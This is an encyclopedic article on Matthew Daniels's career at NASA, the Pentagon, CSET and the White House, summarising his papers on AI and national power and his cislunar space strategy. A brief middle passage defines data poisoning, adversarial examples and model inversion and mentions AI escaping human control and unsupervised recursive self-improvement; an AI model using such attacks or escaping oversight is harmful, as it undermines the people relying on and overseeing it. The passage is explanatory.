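# Matthew Daniels: a career in space and AI policy at NASA, the Pentagon, CSET and the White House

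## Training and government posts in the official biographies

Matthew Daniels is an American engineer who has worked on space programmes and artificial intelligence (AI) at NASA, the US Defense Department, Georgetown University and the White House. He was a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation that opened in January 2019. He had earlier been a technical director at the Pentagon, not CSET, and oversaw the Defense Department's research on AI in that post.

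CSET studies what new technologies mean for national security. Most of Daniels's other posts were in government. NASA Ames is the agency's research centre in Silicon Valley. The Office of Net Assessment compared the long-term military positions of the United States and its rivals. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to dissolve and rebuild it in March 2025. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (the Research and Engineering office) steers the Pentagon's research, and its head is the department's chief technology officer. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates science policy across agencies.

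The main public evidence for Daniels's government posts is seven short biographical notes, most of them undated. Subjects usually supply the initial text for such notes, and five of the seven share nearly the same sentence about his degrees, so agreement among them is weak confirmation. The differences are more useful because they help to put the notes in chronological order.

### Physics, engineering and NASA

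Daniels took a BA in physics at Cornell and then an MS and a PhD in engineering at Stanford, according to *Matthew Daniels*, his biography on the Department of War's website. (The Defense Department has used that name since September 2025.) He was also a fellow at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), a research centre for security policy. None of the seven notes includes a graduation year, an engineering department or the title of his doctoral thesis. The earlier of two Stanford pages, CISAC's *Matthew Daniels*, lists his research interests as space systems, space debris and quantitative modelling, which may hint at the thesis's subject but don't establish it.

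NASA first employed Daniels as a research engineer. According to CSET's *Matthew Daniels*, he worked there on stochastic control, spacecraft design and new science missions. Stochastic control is the mathematics of steering a system when chance affects what happens next. For example, a thruster may fire slightly too long, or a solar panel may collect less power than forecast. Engineers cannot rely on a fixed sequence of commands in these conditions, so they look for a rule that chooses a command for each situation that arises.

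Georgetown Space's *Dr. Matthew Daniels*, a note from the Georgetown years, is more specific and mentions "MDP solvers". MDP stands for Markov decision process, a standard way of writing such a problem down. It needs a list of states the system can be in, a list of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability T(s′ | s, a) that the system then lands in state s′. The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there. A solver is a program that finds the best action for every state. It works backwards from the end. With n steps left, the value of a state is

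Vₙ(s) = the maximum over a of [ R(s, a) + the sum over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × Vₙ₋₁(s′) ], with V₀ = 0.

The best action is the one with the highest total when the reward from acting now is added to the average value of wherever the system may end up.

As an illustration, an imaginary spacecraft has a battery that is either full or low. On each orbit, it can either take a picture or recharge. Any picture earns 10 points, and recharging earns none. Taking a picture on a full battery always leaves the battery low. Taking one on a low battery has a 50% chance of shutting the spacecraft down permanently; otherwise, the battery stays low. In this example, the battery is currently low.

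- With one orbit left, the spacecraft should take the picture. There is no future to protect, and 10 beats 0.
- With two orbits left it should still take the picture. That earns 10 now plus an even chance of 10 more, so 15 on average, while recharging first leaves time for only one picture.
- With three orbits left it should recharge. Recharging leads to two certain pictures, worth 20. Shooting at once earns 10 plus half of 15, which is 17.5.

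The right command for a given battery reading depends on how much of the mission remains, and few people would guess the switching point without calculating it. Real problems have far more states. Save, Bettadpur and Topcu (2025), who have no evident link to Daniels, planned spacecraft operations this way over a fixed number of steps. Their states are mission parameters and their actions are operational adjustments, and the plan had to meet safety guarantees as well as perform well.

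At NASA, Daniels also worked on special projects for the director of Ames, according to the earlier CISAC page. CSET says he joined Ames delegations that set up technology projects with partners in Europe, the Middle East and South America. Georgetown Space lists "missions to save the world", probably a joking reference to planetary defence, the effort to find and deflect asteroids that might hit Earth. The notes do not name any missions, so they do not link Daniels to a particular spacecraft.

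### NASA headquarters and Net Assessment

Daniels moved from engineering to an advisory role in the office of the NASA Administrator. The Department of War describes him as a senior technical adviser there, while CSET describes him as a member of the strategy and plans team who focused on developing cislunar space, roughly the region between Earth and the Moon. Both descriptions could fit the same job, though the first sounds more senior, and neither biography shows how much influence his advice had.

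He then advised the director of the Office of Net Assessment. The order of these two posts is an inference from Georgetown Space, which lists his former positions in the order of Pentagon technical director, Net Assessment and the NASA Administrator's team, then describes how Daniels "started" at NASA. The list appears to run backwards in time. No other note contradicts this order, but none gives dates that would confirm it, and the posts may have overlapped.

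Daniels's role at Net Assessment is not entirely clear, because his official biographies describe it differently. The Department of War biography describes work on US space programmes and AI "at the whole-enterprise level", meaning across the whole Defense Department instead of inside one service or programme. The CSET biography also lists space and AI. The later Stanford page, CISAC's *Matthew Daniels*, gives him a more senior title, "Senior Advisor" to the director, and describes his focus as space and nuclear security, without mentioning AI.

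Daniels may have worked in Net Assessment twice. The CSET biography lists him as a "senior expert" in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which included Net Assessment, while he was at Georgetown, so a second period could have begun then. It could equally have come after the White House. Alternatively, he may have worked there only once, and someone later rewrote the description for readers more interested in nuclear weapons than in AI. The change of title makes a second period somewhat more likely, but the biographies don't contain enough information to be certain.

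### The first Technical Director for AI

Daniels was the first Technical Director for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in the Research and Engineering office. According to the Department of War, he oversaw and focused the department's portfolio of AI research, designed future capabilities, worked with the research organisations of US allies and advised the under secretary. CSET says more specifically that he "managed investments for future U.S. capabilities" and convened bilateral science and defence talks with allied countries.

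Managing investments is a stronger claim than overseeing a portfolio, because an overseer might only review and comment on research budgets that others control. Neither biography includes a sum of money, a staff size, a named programme or a dated decision, so it is unclear how far Daniels could move funds between lines of research.

The Pentagon had another AI organisation in the same period, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which put AI into use. Officials explained the division of labour to a House subcommittee in December 2018, as Cronk (2018) reported for the department's news service in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Address Getting Capabilities to Warfighters*. Lisa Porter, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, talked mostly about unsolved problems. She said that AI systems built for commercial use may not work well in military use, that preparing training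 data takes a great deal of human labour, and that a system trained on one type of data typically does badly on another. She expected the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to look for algorithms that need much less data. In the longer run, she wanted systems that could reason, at least to some extent, as people do.

Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, spoke for the Joint AI Center, which had just opened and had nearly 30 people. Its staff were to choose which military needs to address, deliver working tools quickly, and build shared data, software and cloud services so that each new project would not start from nothing. For spotting objects in drone video, one of Porter's examples, the research side would, roughly speaking, look for a better algorithm, and the centre would get a working one to the people watching the video. The two also had different bosses.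 The witness list in the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2019), the record of a hearing that March, places the centre's director under the chief information officer.

That split outlasted the organisations of 2018. Martell (2023), the head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, told Congress in *Statement for the Record* that the deputy defense secretary had created the office from several separate bodies in February 2022. Yet the Research and Engineering office kept a senior official for AI research. AFOSR's *AI for Humanity* (2023), the programme for an October 2023 webinar held by the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, lists Kimberly Sablon as Principal Director for Trusted AI and Autonomy, overseeing research on AI and autonomy across the department. Her duty closely resembles the one Daniels had under a different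 title.

Daniels held the technical directorship sometime between early 2018 and 2020. The Research and Engineering office began in February 2018, and by the time of the author's note in *The History and Future of US–China Competition and Cooperation in Space* (Daniels, 2020), he was a senior fellow at Georgetown. The newest item in that paper's bibliography dates from May 15, 2020, so the paper appeared after that. The Department of War biography was probably first written in those years too, because one verb in its list of duties is still in the present tense ("architects future capabilities"), as if someone had converted a current biography into a former one and missed a word.

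### A workshop on AI scientists

A workshop in February 2020 might reflect Daniels's work with allies. The Defense Department paid for the event, which brought researchers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan to the Alan Turing Institute in London. *Machine Intelligence for Scientific Discovery and Engineering Invention*, a May 2021 CSET brief on AI as a research tool by Daniels, Toney and colleagues, describes the workshop. The participants backed a challenge that the Japanese researcher Hiroaki Kitano had proposed in 2016, to build AI systems able to make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

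The brief does not establish whether Daniels's office ran the meeting, because it mentions only the Defense Department, which has many offices that pay for research. Carla Gomes, a computer scientist at Cornell, recalled in the AFOSR programme that Gil, Kitano and King had chaired it. WASP (2024), a Swedish research programme on AI, treated the meeting as the first in a series of Nobel-Turing workshops and planned to use the same format of discussions and breakout sessions for a later one. Daniels does not appear as an organiser in any of these accounts.

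The Navy looks like a more likely sponsor of the London meeting, though the evidence doesn't prove that it paid. In October 2020 Ayodeji Coker of the Office of Naval Research Global, the Navy's branch for research abroad, gave a talk on the Nobel Turing Initiative. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's announcement of the talk, *AI Development for Scientific Discovery* (2020), gives 2050 as the target date for such "AI scientists". Daniels and his colleagues thank Coker in their brief. They also thank colleagues at the Turing Institute "for hosting discussions on AI for science", which is some evidence of a personal connection, as at least one of the four presumably took part. It is unknown whether Daniels was still technical director that February, so the workshop cannot safely be counted as an achievement of the post.

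### CSET, the White House and after

Publication dates show when Daniels was at CSET more precisely than the biographies do. The 2020 author's note describes him as a senior fellow and research faculty member at Georgetown, without naming the centre. The May 2021 brief lists him as a senior fellow at CSET. By July 2021, when CSET published his report *National Power After AI*, he had left for a government position that the report does not name. The fellowship therefore ended in early summer 2021 or shortly before, after at least several months and perhaps two years. During the fellowship, he was also a senior expert for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, an adviser to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does defence research, and an affiliate of CISAC.

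The next firm dates relate to a White House post. Space Symposium 365's *Dr. Matthew Daniels*, a speaker's profile on a conference website, lists him as OSTP's Assistant Director for Space Security and Special Projects. It accompanies recordings of two panels, one on planetary defence from April 27, 2023 and one on cislunar policy from May 5. OSTP may have been the unnamed employer of July 2021, but the gap of nearly two years leaves room for another job.

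Set side by side in their probable order, the seven notes also differ over his honours.

| Biography | Position when written | Defense Department medals |
|---|---|---|
| CISAC, earlier page | Office of the Secretary of Defense; adjunct professor at Georgetown | none mentioned |
| Department of War | Technical Director for AI, with later edits | one |
| Daniels, author's note of 2020 | senior fellow at Georgetown | one |
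| Georgetown Space | senior fellow at Georgetown | none mentioned |
| CSET | senior fellow at CSET, with later edits | one |
| Space Symposium 365 | assistant director at OSTP | one |
| CISAC, later page | "technology and policy leader in Washington and New York" | two |

The medal in the middle rows is the Department of Defense Medal for Distinguished Public Service, which Daniels had received by 2020. The simplest explanation for the different counts is that Daniels received a second medal after the conference profile was written, during or after the White House years. The later CISAC page gives no dates or reasons for either award and uses the looser name "Distinguished Service medals", so the second may be a different decoration.

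The same page is the only one that mentions an asteroid named after him. The Catalina Sky Survey, an asteroid search in Arizona, discovered 22028 Matthewdaniels, which was named in recognition of his work on planetary defence. He worked on planetary defence at the White House, along with national security in space, lunar exploration and space cooperation with India.

The later CISAC biography, which was on Stanford's website in February 2026, is also the latest evidence of Daniels's current work. It describes him as working in Washington and New York on space security, exploration and technology strategy, and lists him as a CISAC affiliate and a member of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank and membership organization. It describes all his government posts in the past tense and lists no current employer.

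## Research on AI and national power at CSET

Two papers from Daniels's CSET fellowship contain much more about what he thinks of AI than the biographies, which mostly list his posts and duties. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), written with Ben Chang, a fellow at the centre, examines how AI would affect the long-term competition between the United States and China. Two months earlier, Daniels had published the brief on AI as a research tool with Autumn Toney, Melissa Flagg and Charles Yang. Neither paper identifies who wrote which passage, so both are evidence of views Daniels was willing to sign jointly, though any one sentence may have come from a colleague.

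### Why a race is the wrong picture

Daniels and Chang expect AI to change, over decades, how states acquire power and what they want to do with it. They think a country that only tries to adopt AI faster will miss larger opportunities to adapt. This is their main objection to the approach of many analysts, who ask how much AI will improve what each country already has, for example by making its aircraft and businesses 10% faster. On that view, the two countries are in a race that will be won by whoever uses AI most and soonest. Daniels and Chang also object that AI brings new weaknesses, costs and accidents, so faster adoption is sometimes worse.

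They define national power as a state's relative ability to get what it wants in international affairs, and they doubt that any single formula can measure it. A 2011 survey counted 69 proposed equations, and such measures tend to do badly when analysts apply them widely. In 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its economic output, yet it built a navy that challenged the American one in wartime.

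Daniels and Chang propose an "evolutionary" view, in which a major innovation resembles a change in the environment, such as the start of an ice age. Traits that were a handicap can become useful, and vice versa. Railways benefited countries rich in the raw materials for steel. AI that needs a lot of data may similarly favour authoritarian governments, which already collect records on their own people. States can adapt, some better than others. The change can be slow. Industrialisation took decades and was revolutionary because of its eventual scale.

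They write of "coefficients" and of a new "primary term", as if power were a sum. A toy equation makes their framework easier to follow:

power = a × population + b × industry + c × scientific talent

An innovation can add a new element to the sum, such as compute, or change the weights a, b and c. It can also change what governments try to do with their power, which the equation leaves out. The equation is only an illustration, because Daniels and Chang say no general equation exists.

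Daniels and his co-author write that the paper "benefitted directly" from a summer study on AI at the Office of Net Assessment in 2016. In their notes, they credit Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, with bringing to their attention the old idea that machines are beginning to take on mental work in an organised way. He raised it in July 2016, during a discussion on the review board of a Defense Department summer study. That was probably the same study, though the notes also cite a different one from that summer, on autonomy. At least one of the two seems to have heard Danzig, and it was more likely Daniels, because he worked for Net Assessment's director. If so, he was already involved in the Pentagon's thinking about AI two years before the Research and Engineering office opened.

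### New elements: compute and organisations that can use it

Before the Industrial Revolution, a group's military power depended mostly on how many people it could arm. Afterwards, it also depended on the factories that produced ships, tanks and planes, and on the resources to run them. Daniels and Chang expect AI to add new elements of power in the same way, and they list four: data, AI scientists and engineers, compute, and organisations adapted to AI. They examine the last two in detail.

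Their case for compute starts from OpenAI's figures for the 2010s. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a system that classified images, and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go. The two figures are consistent, because 300,000-fold growth is about 18 doublings, which take a little over five years at that pace. They do not show how fast compute has grown since the 2010s.

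Daniels and Chang also expected military demand for compute to rise. Armed forces could use simulations where they had little real data, and would need computing power to combine intelligence from many sources and to run autonomous systems in the field. But the Energy Department's supercomputers were mostly specialised for other tasks, and their security rules made them hard for other agencies to use, so commercial cloud services might serve the government better. Compute can move between countries more easily than many traded goods, and new ways of sharing it, perhaps through satellite internet, could encourage international partnerships.

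An organisation may own all this and still fail to use it. President Eisenhower had to press the US Air Force directly to get it to adopt intercontinental missiles rather than rely only on crewed bombers. Many European states declined to copy Napoleon's mass army, even after his victories, because it threatened the hierarchy in their own forces. With AI, much of the difficulty is in handling data. A military may have thousands of sensors, but someone must still label, clean and merge their data and monitor it for tampering.

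### AI safety as an engineering problem

Daniels and Chang treat AI safety as part of the same organisational challenge. Deep learning models are very hard to interpret, so people who rely on them for critical tasks risk accidents they cannot foresee. Daniels and Chang quote Michael Jordan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who likened early large AI systems to bridges that were built before civil engineering was a rigorous discipline and sometimes fell down.

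Attackers can also cause AI systems to fail or expose data. Data poisoning is tampering with the data a system learns from so that it learns the wrong thing. An adversarial example is an image, sound or other input that makes a system malfunction. Model inversion recovers the data used to train a model, which may be private or classified. Daniels and Chang call for investment in testing and for a proper engineering discipline for AI.

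They predict that people will use AI "despite substantial design and security issues" because it is so valuable, and compare its next two or three decades to the position of information technology in the 1990s. Organisations that learn early to manage the problems will have an advantage. This is a good argument for a government to pay for testing, since it makes safety a source of strength. It is less helpful to an official who has to decide whether a system is too dangerous to use at all.

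Daniels and Chang do not discuss AI escaping human control or working against its operators in the main text, the appendix or the notes. The closest passage in the appendix distinguishes intelligence from autonomy, which they define as the delegation of decisions. A landmine has autonomy without intelligence, and a pilot's information system can have intelligence without autonomy. One note cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about accidents. Another describes the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when automated trading programs helped push the Dow Jones share index down 1,000 points in minutes. The dangers they cover are malfunctions and unplanned interactions between machines.

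That gap is more noticeable now. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, unless humans oversee it. His reason was that researchers are still uncertain about alignment, meaning whether AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend.

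### Changed factors: fewer people, more scientists

Industrialisation also changed the importance of things that states already had. Inventive scientists and engineers, for example, became more important. Daniels and Chang expect AI to continue that trend and to make population size less important. They offer these two changes as examples rather than a full list.

On population, Daniels and Chang argue that AI will take over routine mental work, as machines once took over routine physical work. Examples include identifying equipment that needs maintenance and searching reconnaissance images. Autonomous weapons may also reduce the number of soldiers a country must send into combat. Defence planners might one day count these systems, and the domestic supply of chips for them, as they once counted men of military age. This could help technologically advanced countries with ageing populations,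 including China. Daniels and Chang expected China to keep a larger population than the United States for the foreseeable future, so their argument implies that this advantage will shrink, though they don't draw that conclusion.

Scientists are different, in their view, because AI multiplies what each one can do. AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind, had begun to predict the shapes of proteins about as accurately as slow, skilled laboratory work. Another system laid out computer chips better than human engineers, and Google used it to design its own AI chips. Machine translation and automatic literature reviews would help researchers keep up with work in other languages and fields. Scientists would then be to AI what steel was to railways, and the countries that already had the best scientists, or could attract them, would gain most.

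Daniels and Chang also thought that future AI systems might solve scientific puzzles that had defeated "humanity's best minds". The precedent was DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly with a move that no expert had expected.

### Altered goals: social control and information warfare

Before industrialisation, conquering land was one of the main ways for a state to become richer and safer, because farming and manufacturing improved so slowly. Once new technology could raise output, trade and productivity often became better ways to do this. Daniels and Chang acknowledge that states' ultimate goals, wealth and security, stay the same, so "altered goals" is a slightly misleading name for this part of the framework. They worry about AI here for two reasons.

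Daniels and Chang wrote that AI may make authoritarian rule cheaper. They cited research on East Germany, where more than 1.5% of the population worked for the secret police as employees or informers. Human surveillance needs more staff as it covers more citizens. Software can go through camera footage, bank records and social media posts with far less labour, and the data it gathers can help to train the next system. Daniels and Chang believed that China was well placed to benefit from this cycle and would export the tools. According to other CSET research, more than 80 countries had adopted Chinese surveillance technology since 2008.

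Daniels and Chang also suggest that AI might reduce the harm governments do when they intervene in markets. Large firms such as Walmart already use software to plan their supplies on the scale of a small economy. But Daniels and Chang don't think AI would make central planning work, because corruption and planners' shifting aims would remain.

The other worry is information warfare. In 2013 hackers posted a false report from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and trading programs reacted, briefly wiping about $130 billion off the stock market. Better AI could let governments cheaply aim false material at particular people and groups in other countries. China might decide that propaganda is its best way of taking Taiwan.

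This part has less evidence behind it than the others. The East German figure shows that human surveillance was expensive, but Daniels and Chang give no comparable figure for automated surveillance. They concede in a note that surveillance may damage an economy by eroding trust, although they think cameras and software might do less damage than neighbours who inform on each other. They call the effects on surveillance and markets uncertain. They argue more firmly that Chinese leaders probably believe AI will help them control society, which could affect policy whether or not the belief is correct.

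### Recommendations and the outlook for China

Many of Daniels and Chang's recommendations follow from the framework. They want the United States to lead in producing and sharing compute, train people in AI engineering, reform how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies handle data, and admit more skilled immigrants in science and technology. They suggest supporting kinds of AI that depend less on centralised data, to counter the authoritarian advantage, and building institutions that can adapt quickly to information attacks. They also say American officials should study how other countries use AI without assuming that rivals think as they do, and should not expect allies to copy US policy.

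Their long-range forecast favours the United States. They expected China's organisations, many of them new and energetic, to keep adapting for perhaps 10 to 20 years, after which an authoritarian government's pressure to conform would make new ideas harder to produce and test. They thought America's main problem, its slow and rigid institutions, was more temporary, and that its openness to argument and foreign talent would last. They call this forecast speculative, and it depends heavily on the United States continuing to attract and admit foreign scientists.

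### Counting AI in fast-growing research

The earlier brief tried to support the claim that AI multiplies scientists' work with evidence from more than a few famous systems. Daniels and colleagues used CSET's map of science, which covers about 90% of the world's scientific publications and groups papers into research clusters based on direct citations between them. A separate program estimates which papers concern AI, and each cluster takes one of 19 subject labels from the majority of its labelled papers. Daniels and colleagues then narrowed the map in steps.

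| Filter | Clusters left | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| All research clusters | 126,925 | |
| At least 10% of papers related to AI | 5,221 | 4.1% |
| Main subject is not computer science | 1,170 | 22.4% |
| Growing at least 20% a year over three years | 340 | 29.1% |
| Growing at least 100% a year | 50 | 14.7% |

The 340 clusters contain 308,208 papers, and the 50 fastest-growing contain 39,488. Engineering, mathematics and medicine have the most clusters in both groups, but biology, chemistry, materials science, environmental science and psychology also appear. Daniels, Toney, Flagg and Yang wanted to know whether AI's early effects would stay within one or two subjects. The effects were clearly broader, with AI papers part of fast-growing work in many fields by 2021.

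The count cannot establish their stronger claim, that AI had "begun accelerating growth" in those fields. About 29% of the AI-related clusters outside computer science grew by at least 20% a year, but the brief gives no equivalent figure for clusters with little or no AI. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether AI-related clusters were more likely to grow quickly. Even if they were, AI may not be the cause, because AI researchers may simply join fields that are already growing and have money to spend.

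The 10% threshold is also low, since as many as nine in ten papers in a qualifying cluster may have nothing to do with AI. More papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries.

The brief's advice is sensible even without proof of causation. Daniels and his co-authors called for more scientists trained in AI and for machine-readable publications and data. They cited a collection of more than 400,000 articles on the COVID-19 virus and related viruses as an early example. They also recommended ready-made AI tools for each discipline, open scientific challenges modelled on the Pentagon's contests for driverless cars, and joint work with Britain and Japan.

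### The forecasts in 2026

Daniels and Chang's boldest expectation, that AI might solve puzzles that had defeated the best human minds, has come true. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

The same success makes their claim about scientists harder to defend. They expected AI to replace routine mental work and multiply the rest, but finding a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades is not routine. If a model can do that, a country's access to the model may matter more than how many mathematicians it has. Scientists are still valuable because people have to choose the problems and put the answers to use, but it is much less clear that AI will keep making them more valuable.

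Research on AI itself raises the same question. In November 2026 an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR had unusual access to the company for the review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

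METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. He used a simple model:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, doubling labour while compute stays the same raises progress by about 46%, and doubling both doubles progress. Labour can be human or AI, which is a problem for Daniels and Chang's steel comparison. The comparison works only if AI needs human scientists as railways needed steel, but in this model AI can do the scientists' work.

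Their emphasis on compute has held up only in part. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that this was bad news for international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic's most capable models may well have exceeded 10^26 operations. If good algorithms can substitute for many chips, control over chip-making is also a weaker source of national power than Daniels and Chang supposed.

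Even so, Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Tadepalli's model helps explain why. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Daniels and Chang were probably right that compute would become an element of power, but they measured it by the largest training runs, a measure that now looks incomplete.

Their advice on data has held up better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the figure Kaplan gave, so the ratio may be different for leading models. The gains from data came from wider collection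 and better filtering of public text, which supports the argument that handling data well matters as much as having a lot of it. This is weaker support for the idea that surveillance gives authoritarian states an edge in AI generally, because files on citizens are a very different kind of data.

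## Space policy before and during the White House post

Daniels wrote about rivalry with China in space before he and Chang wrote about it in AI. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory commissioned a series of papers on whether the United States and China should cut their technological ties, and Daniels's 2020 paper covered space. Space was an unusual subject for the series because the two countries had few ties left to cut in that field. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, co-wrote the introduction to the series and commented on Daniels's drafts.

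### Two separate space programmes

Daniels began with the case of Tsien Hsue-shen, a rocket engineer who came to the United States to study at MIT and later worked at Caltech. The US government deported him in 1955, after years of accusations that he was a Communist. He then helped China build its first ballistic missiles and its first satellite. Daniels took the case as a warning that attempts to control a rival's access to technology can backfire.

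By 2020 two American policies, one of them export control, were mainly responsible for keeping the American and Chinese space programmes apart. In 1999, after American satellite makers had helped to investigate two failed Chinese launches, Congress classed satellites as munitions. The new rules covered sales to every country, and officials enforced them very broadly. One company had to send security officers to Russia with an aluminium stand that looked like a coffee table, because the stand counted as part of a satellite.

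The other policy is the Wolf Amendment, which Congress passed in 2011 and was still renewing every year when Daniels wrote. It bars NASA and OSTP, where Daniels later worked, from spending money on bilateral work with China unless Congress authorises the work or the agency certifies that China will gain no sensitive technology or information.

He expected the barriers to slow China for a while, but not to leave it with inferior space technology a decade later. China could get technology from Europe and Russia, and it was making more of its own. European companies had started designing satellites without American parts to escape the rules. The French company Alcatel Space doubled its market share between 1998 and 2004. The American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 42% in 2002–06, according to government figures that Daniels quoted, though he noted that experts dispute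 them.

These figures are weak evidence against the 2020 policy because they come from years when the controls affected trade with all countries. In 2014 the United States relaxed the controls for many allies but kept the restrictions on China. A rule aimed only at China has smaller costs that are harder to measure, as Daniels's list of costs and benefits suggests. The table shows the costs and benefits for the United States.

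| Policy | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Keep useful technology from China's military; bring business to American launch companies | Possible long-term losses for American companies; some extra cost in working with allies; fewer rockets to choose from; less joint research |
| Limits on civil cooperation | Keep technical and operating knowledge from China's military; avoid seeming to endorse Chinese policies; reduce the risk of hacking and of one-sided exchanges | Less knowledge of China's plans; fewer chances to lead coalitions; no regular channel for handling incidents; perhaps closer ties between China and Russia |

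Daniels considered the loss of knowledge about China's space programmes the most serious drawback of the limits on civil cooperation. China can already learn a lot about NASA, which works largely in the open and separately from the military. Americans know much less about China's programmes, which mix civil and military work. But talks would help only if China were open in return, and Daniels doubted that it would be. In 2006 Michael Griffin, the first NASA administrator to visit China's space agency, cut his trip short when he learned that his hosts would limit access to a launch centre.

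For leaders who wanted to try anyway, Daniels ranked ten activities by how much technical exchange they need. The list starts with visits by agency leaders and exchanges of tracking data, moves on to instruments on each other's spacecraft, a Chinese astronaut's visit to the International Space Station and joint robotic missions, and ends with joint laboratories for human spaceflight. A president could start on the easier ones under the Wolf Amendment's exception. In 2019, for example, NASA coordinated with the Chinese government and Congress to photograph the landing site of China's Chang'e-4 probe from lunar orbit. Easing export controls on China would take an act of Congress, which Daniels thought "politically implausible at best".

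His advice depended on what the United States wanted. If its main aim was primacy in space, continued separation was probably better. If it cared more about setting international rules and reducing the risk of conflict, it should perhaps relax the restrictions slightly, mostly in civil space. He did not choose between the two aims, but he endorsed the general direction of American policy and thought it wise to reduce technology leaks through Europe. In either case, he wanted Washington to focus on its own strengths, because it controls its own programme and can influence China's only indirectly.

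### A strategy for the space around the Moon

At OSTP, Daniels chaired the interagency group that wrote the National Science and Technology Council's *National Cislunar Science & Technology Strategy* (2022). OSTP coordinates agencies through this council. The group's members came from seven departments and agencies, including NASA, the Defense Department, the State Department and the National Science Foundation, and from four White House offices. The group's membership list shows that Daniels was at OSTP by November 2022, some months before the conference recordings that accompany his speaker's profile.

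The group defined cislunar space as the region beyond geosynchronous orbit where the gravity of the Earth or the Moon dominates, including the Moon's surface. Geosynchronous orbit is the high orbit in which a satellite circles the Earth once a day. OSTP released the strategy on November 17 along with a fact sheet, the White House's *First National Cislunar Science & Technology Strategy* (2022). The strategy came then because NASA expected at least as much human activity in the region over the next ten years as there had been since 1957.

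The strategy has four objectives: research, international cooperation, space situational awareness, and communications with navigation and timing. The research covers the effects of radiation and weak gravity on health, and what people would need for a long stay, such as landers that can refuel, power on the surface, and ways to use lunar materials. For cooperation, the group proposed an International Lunar Year, modelled on the International Geophysical Year of the 1950s, and common practices for avoiding collisions, limiting debris and rescuing astronauts.

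Some of these aims conflict. The Moon blocks radio noise from the Earth, so its far side could be the best place for certain radio telescopes, but satellites relaying messages around the Moon could interfere with them. In a 2023 Planetary Society podcast interview, *The White House's Matt Daniels on the U.S.'s New Cislunar Strategy*, Daniels gave this as an example of what the government learns by looking beyond NASA. The concern came from the National Science Foundation, which runs telescopes on the ground.

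### Why spacecraft near the Moon need tracking and timing

Satellite operators near the Earth can use GPS chips and buy tracking and data links as services. Daniels told The Planetary Society that none of this existed at the Moon, where owners had lost spacecraft and had to search for them. They could ask for time on NASA's Deep Space Network, the antennas that exchange signals with distant probes, but the network serves the whole solar system, and NASA did not design it for tens or hundreds of spacecraft at the Moon.

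Objects in cislunar space are difficult to track, partly because the region has more than 2,000 times the volume of the space inside geosynchronous orbit. Their paths are also harder to predict. The path of a satellite near the Earth depends mostly on the Earth's gravity, so a short set of numbers can describe its orbit. Further out, the Moon's pull matters too, and a small disturbance can lead to a very different path, so trackers have to look often or they lose the object. A follow-up document, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Cislunar Science & Technology Action Plan* (2024), adds that some older sensors accept instructions only in the format meant for orbits around the Earth. Debris is also a longer-lasting danger, because the Moon has no atmosphere to drag it down.

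Navigation depends on clocks. Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver works out its distance from the satellite by how long the signal took to arrive:

distance to satellite i = c × (t − b − tᵢ)

Here c is the speed of light, tᵢ is the time the signal left, t is the arrival time on the receiver's clock, and b is the error in that clock. The receiver has to find four unknowns, b and its own three coordinates, so it needs signals from four satellites. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a one-microsecond error in a satellite's clock makes the distance wrong by 300 metres.

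A similar system at the Moon would need an agreed lunar time, a subject Daniels liked. Clocks on the Moon gain more than 50 microseconds a day on clocks on Earth because the Moon's gravity is weaker. Light travels about 15 kilometres in 50 microseconds, so spacecraft and ground stations that use both kinds of clock must correct for the difference. The system may also need gravity maps, because the Moon's mass is uneven.

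### Leadership, rules and China

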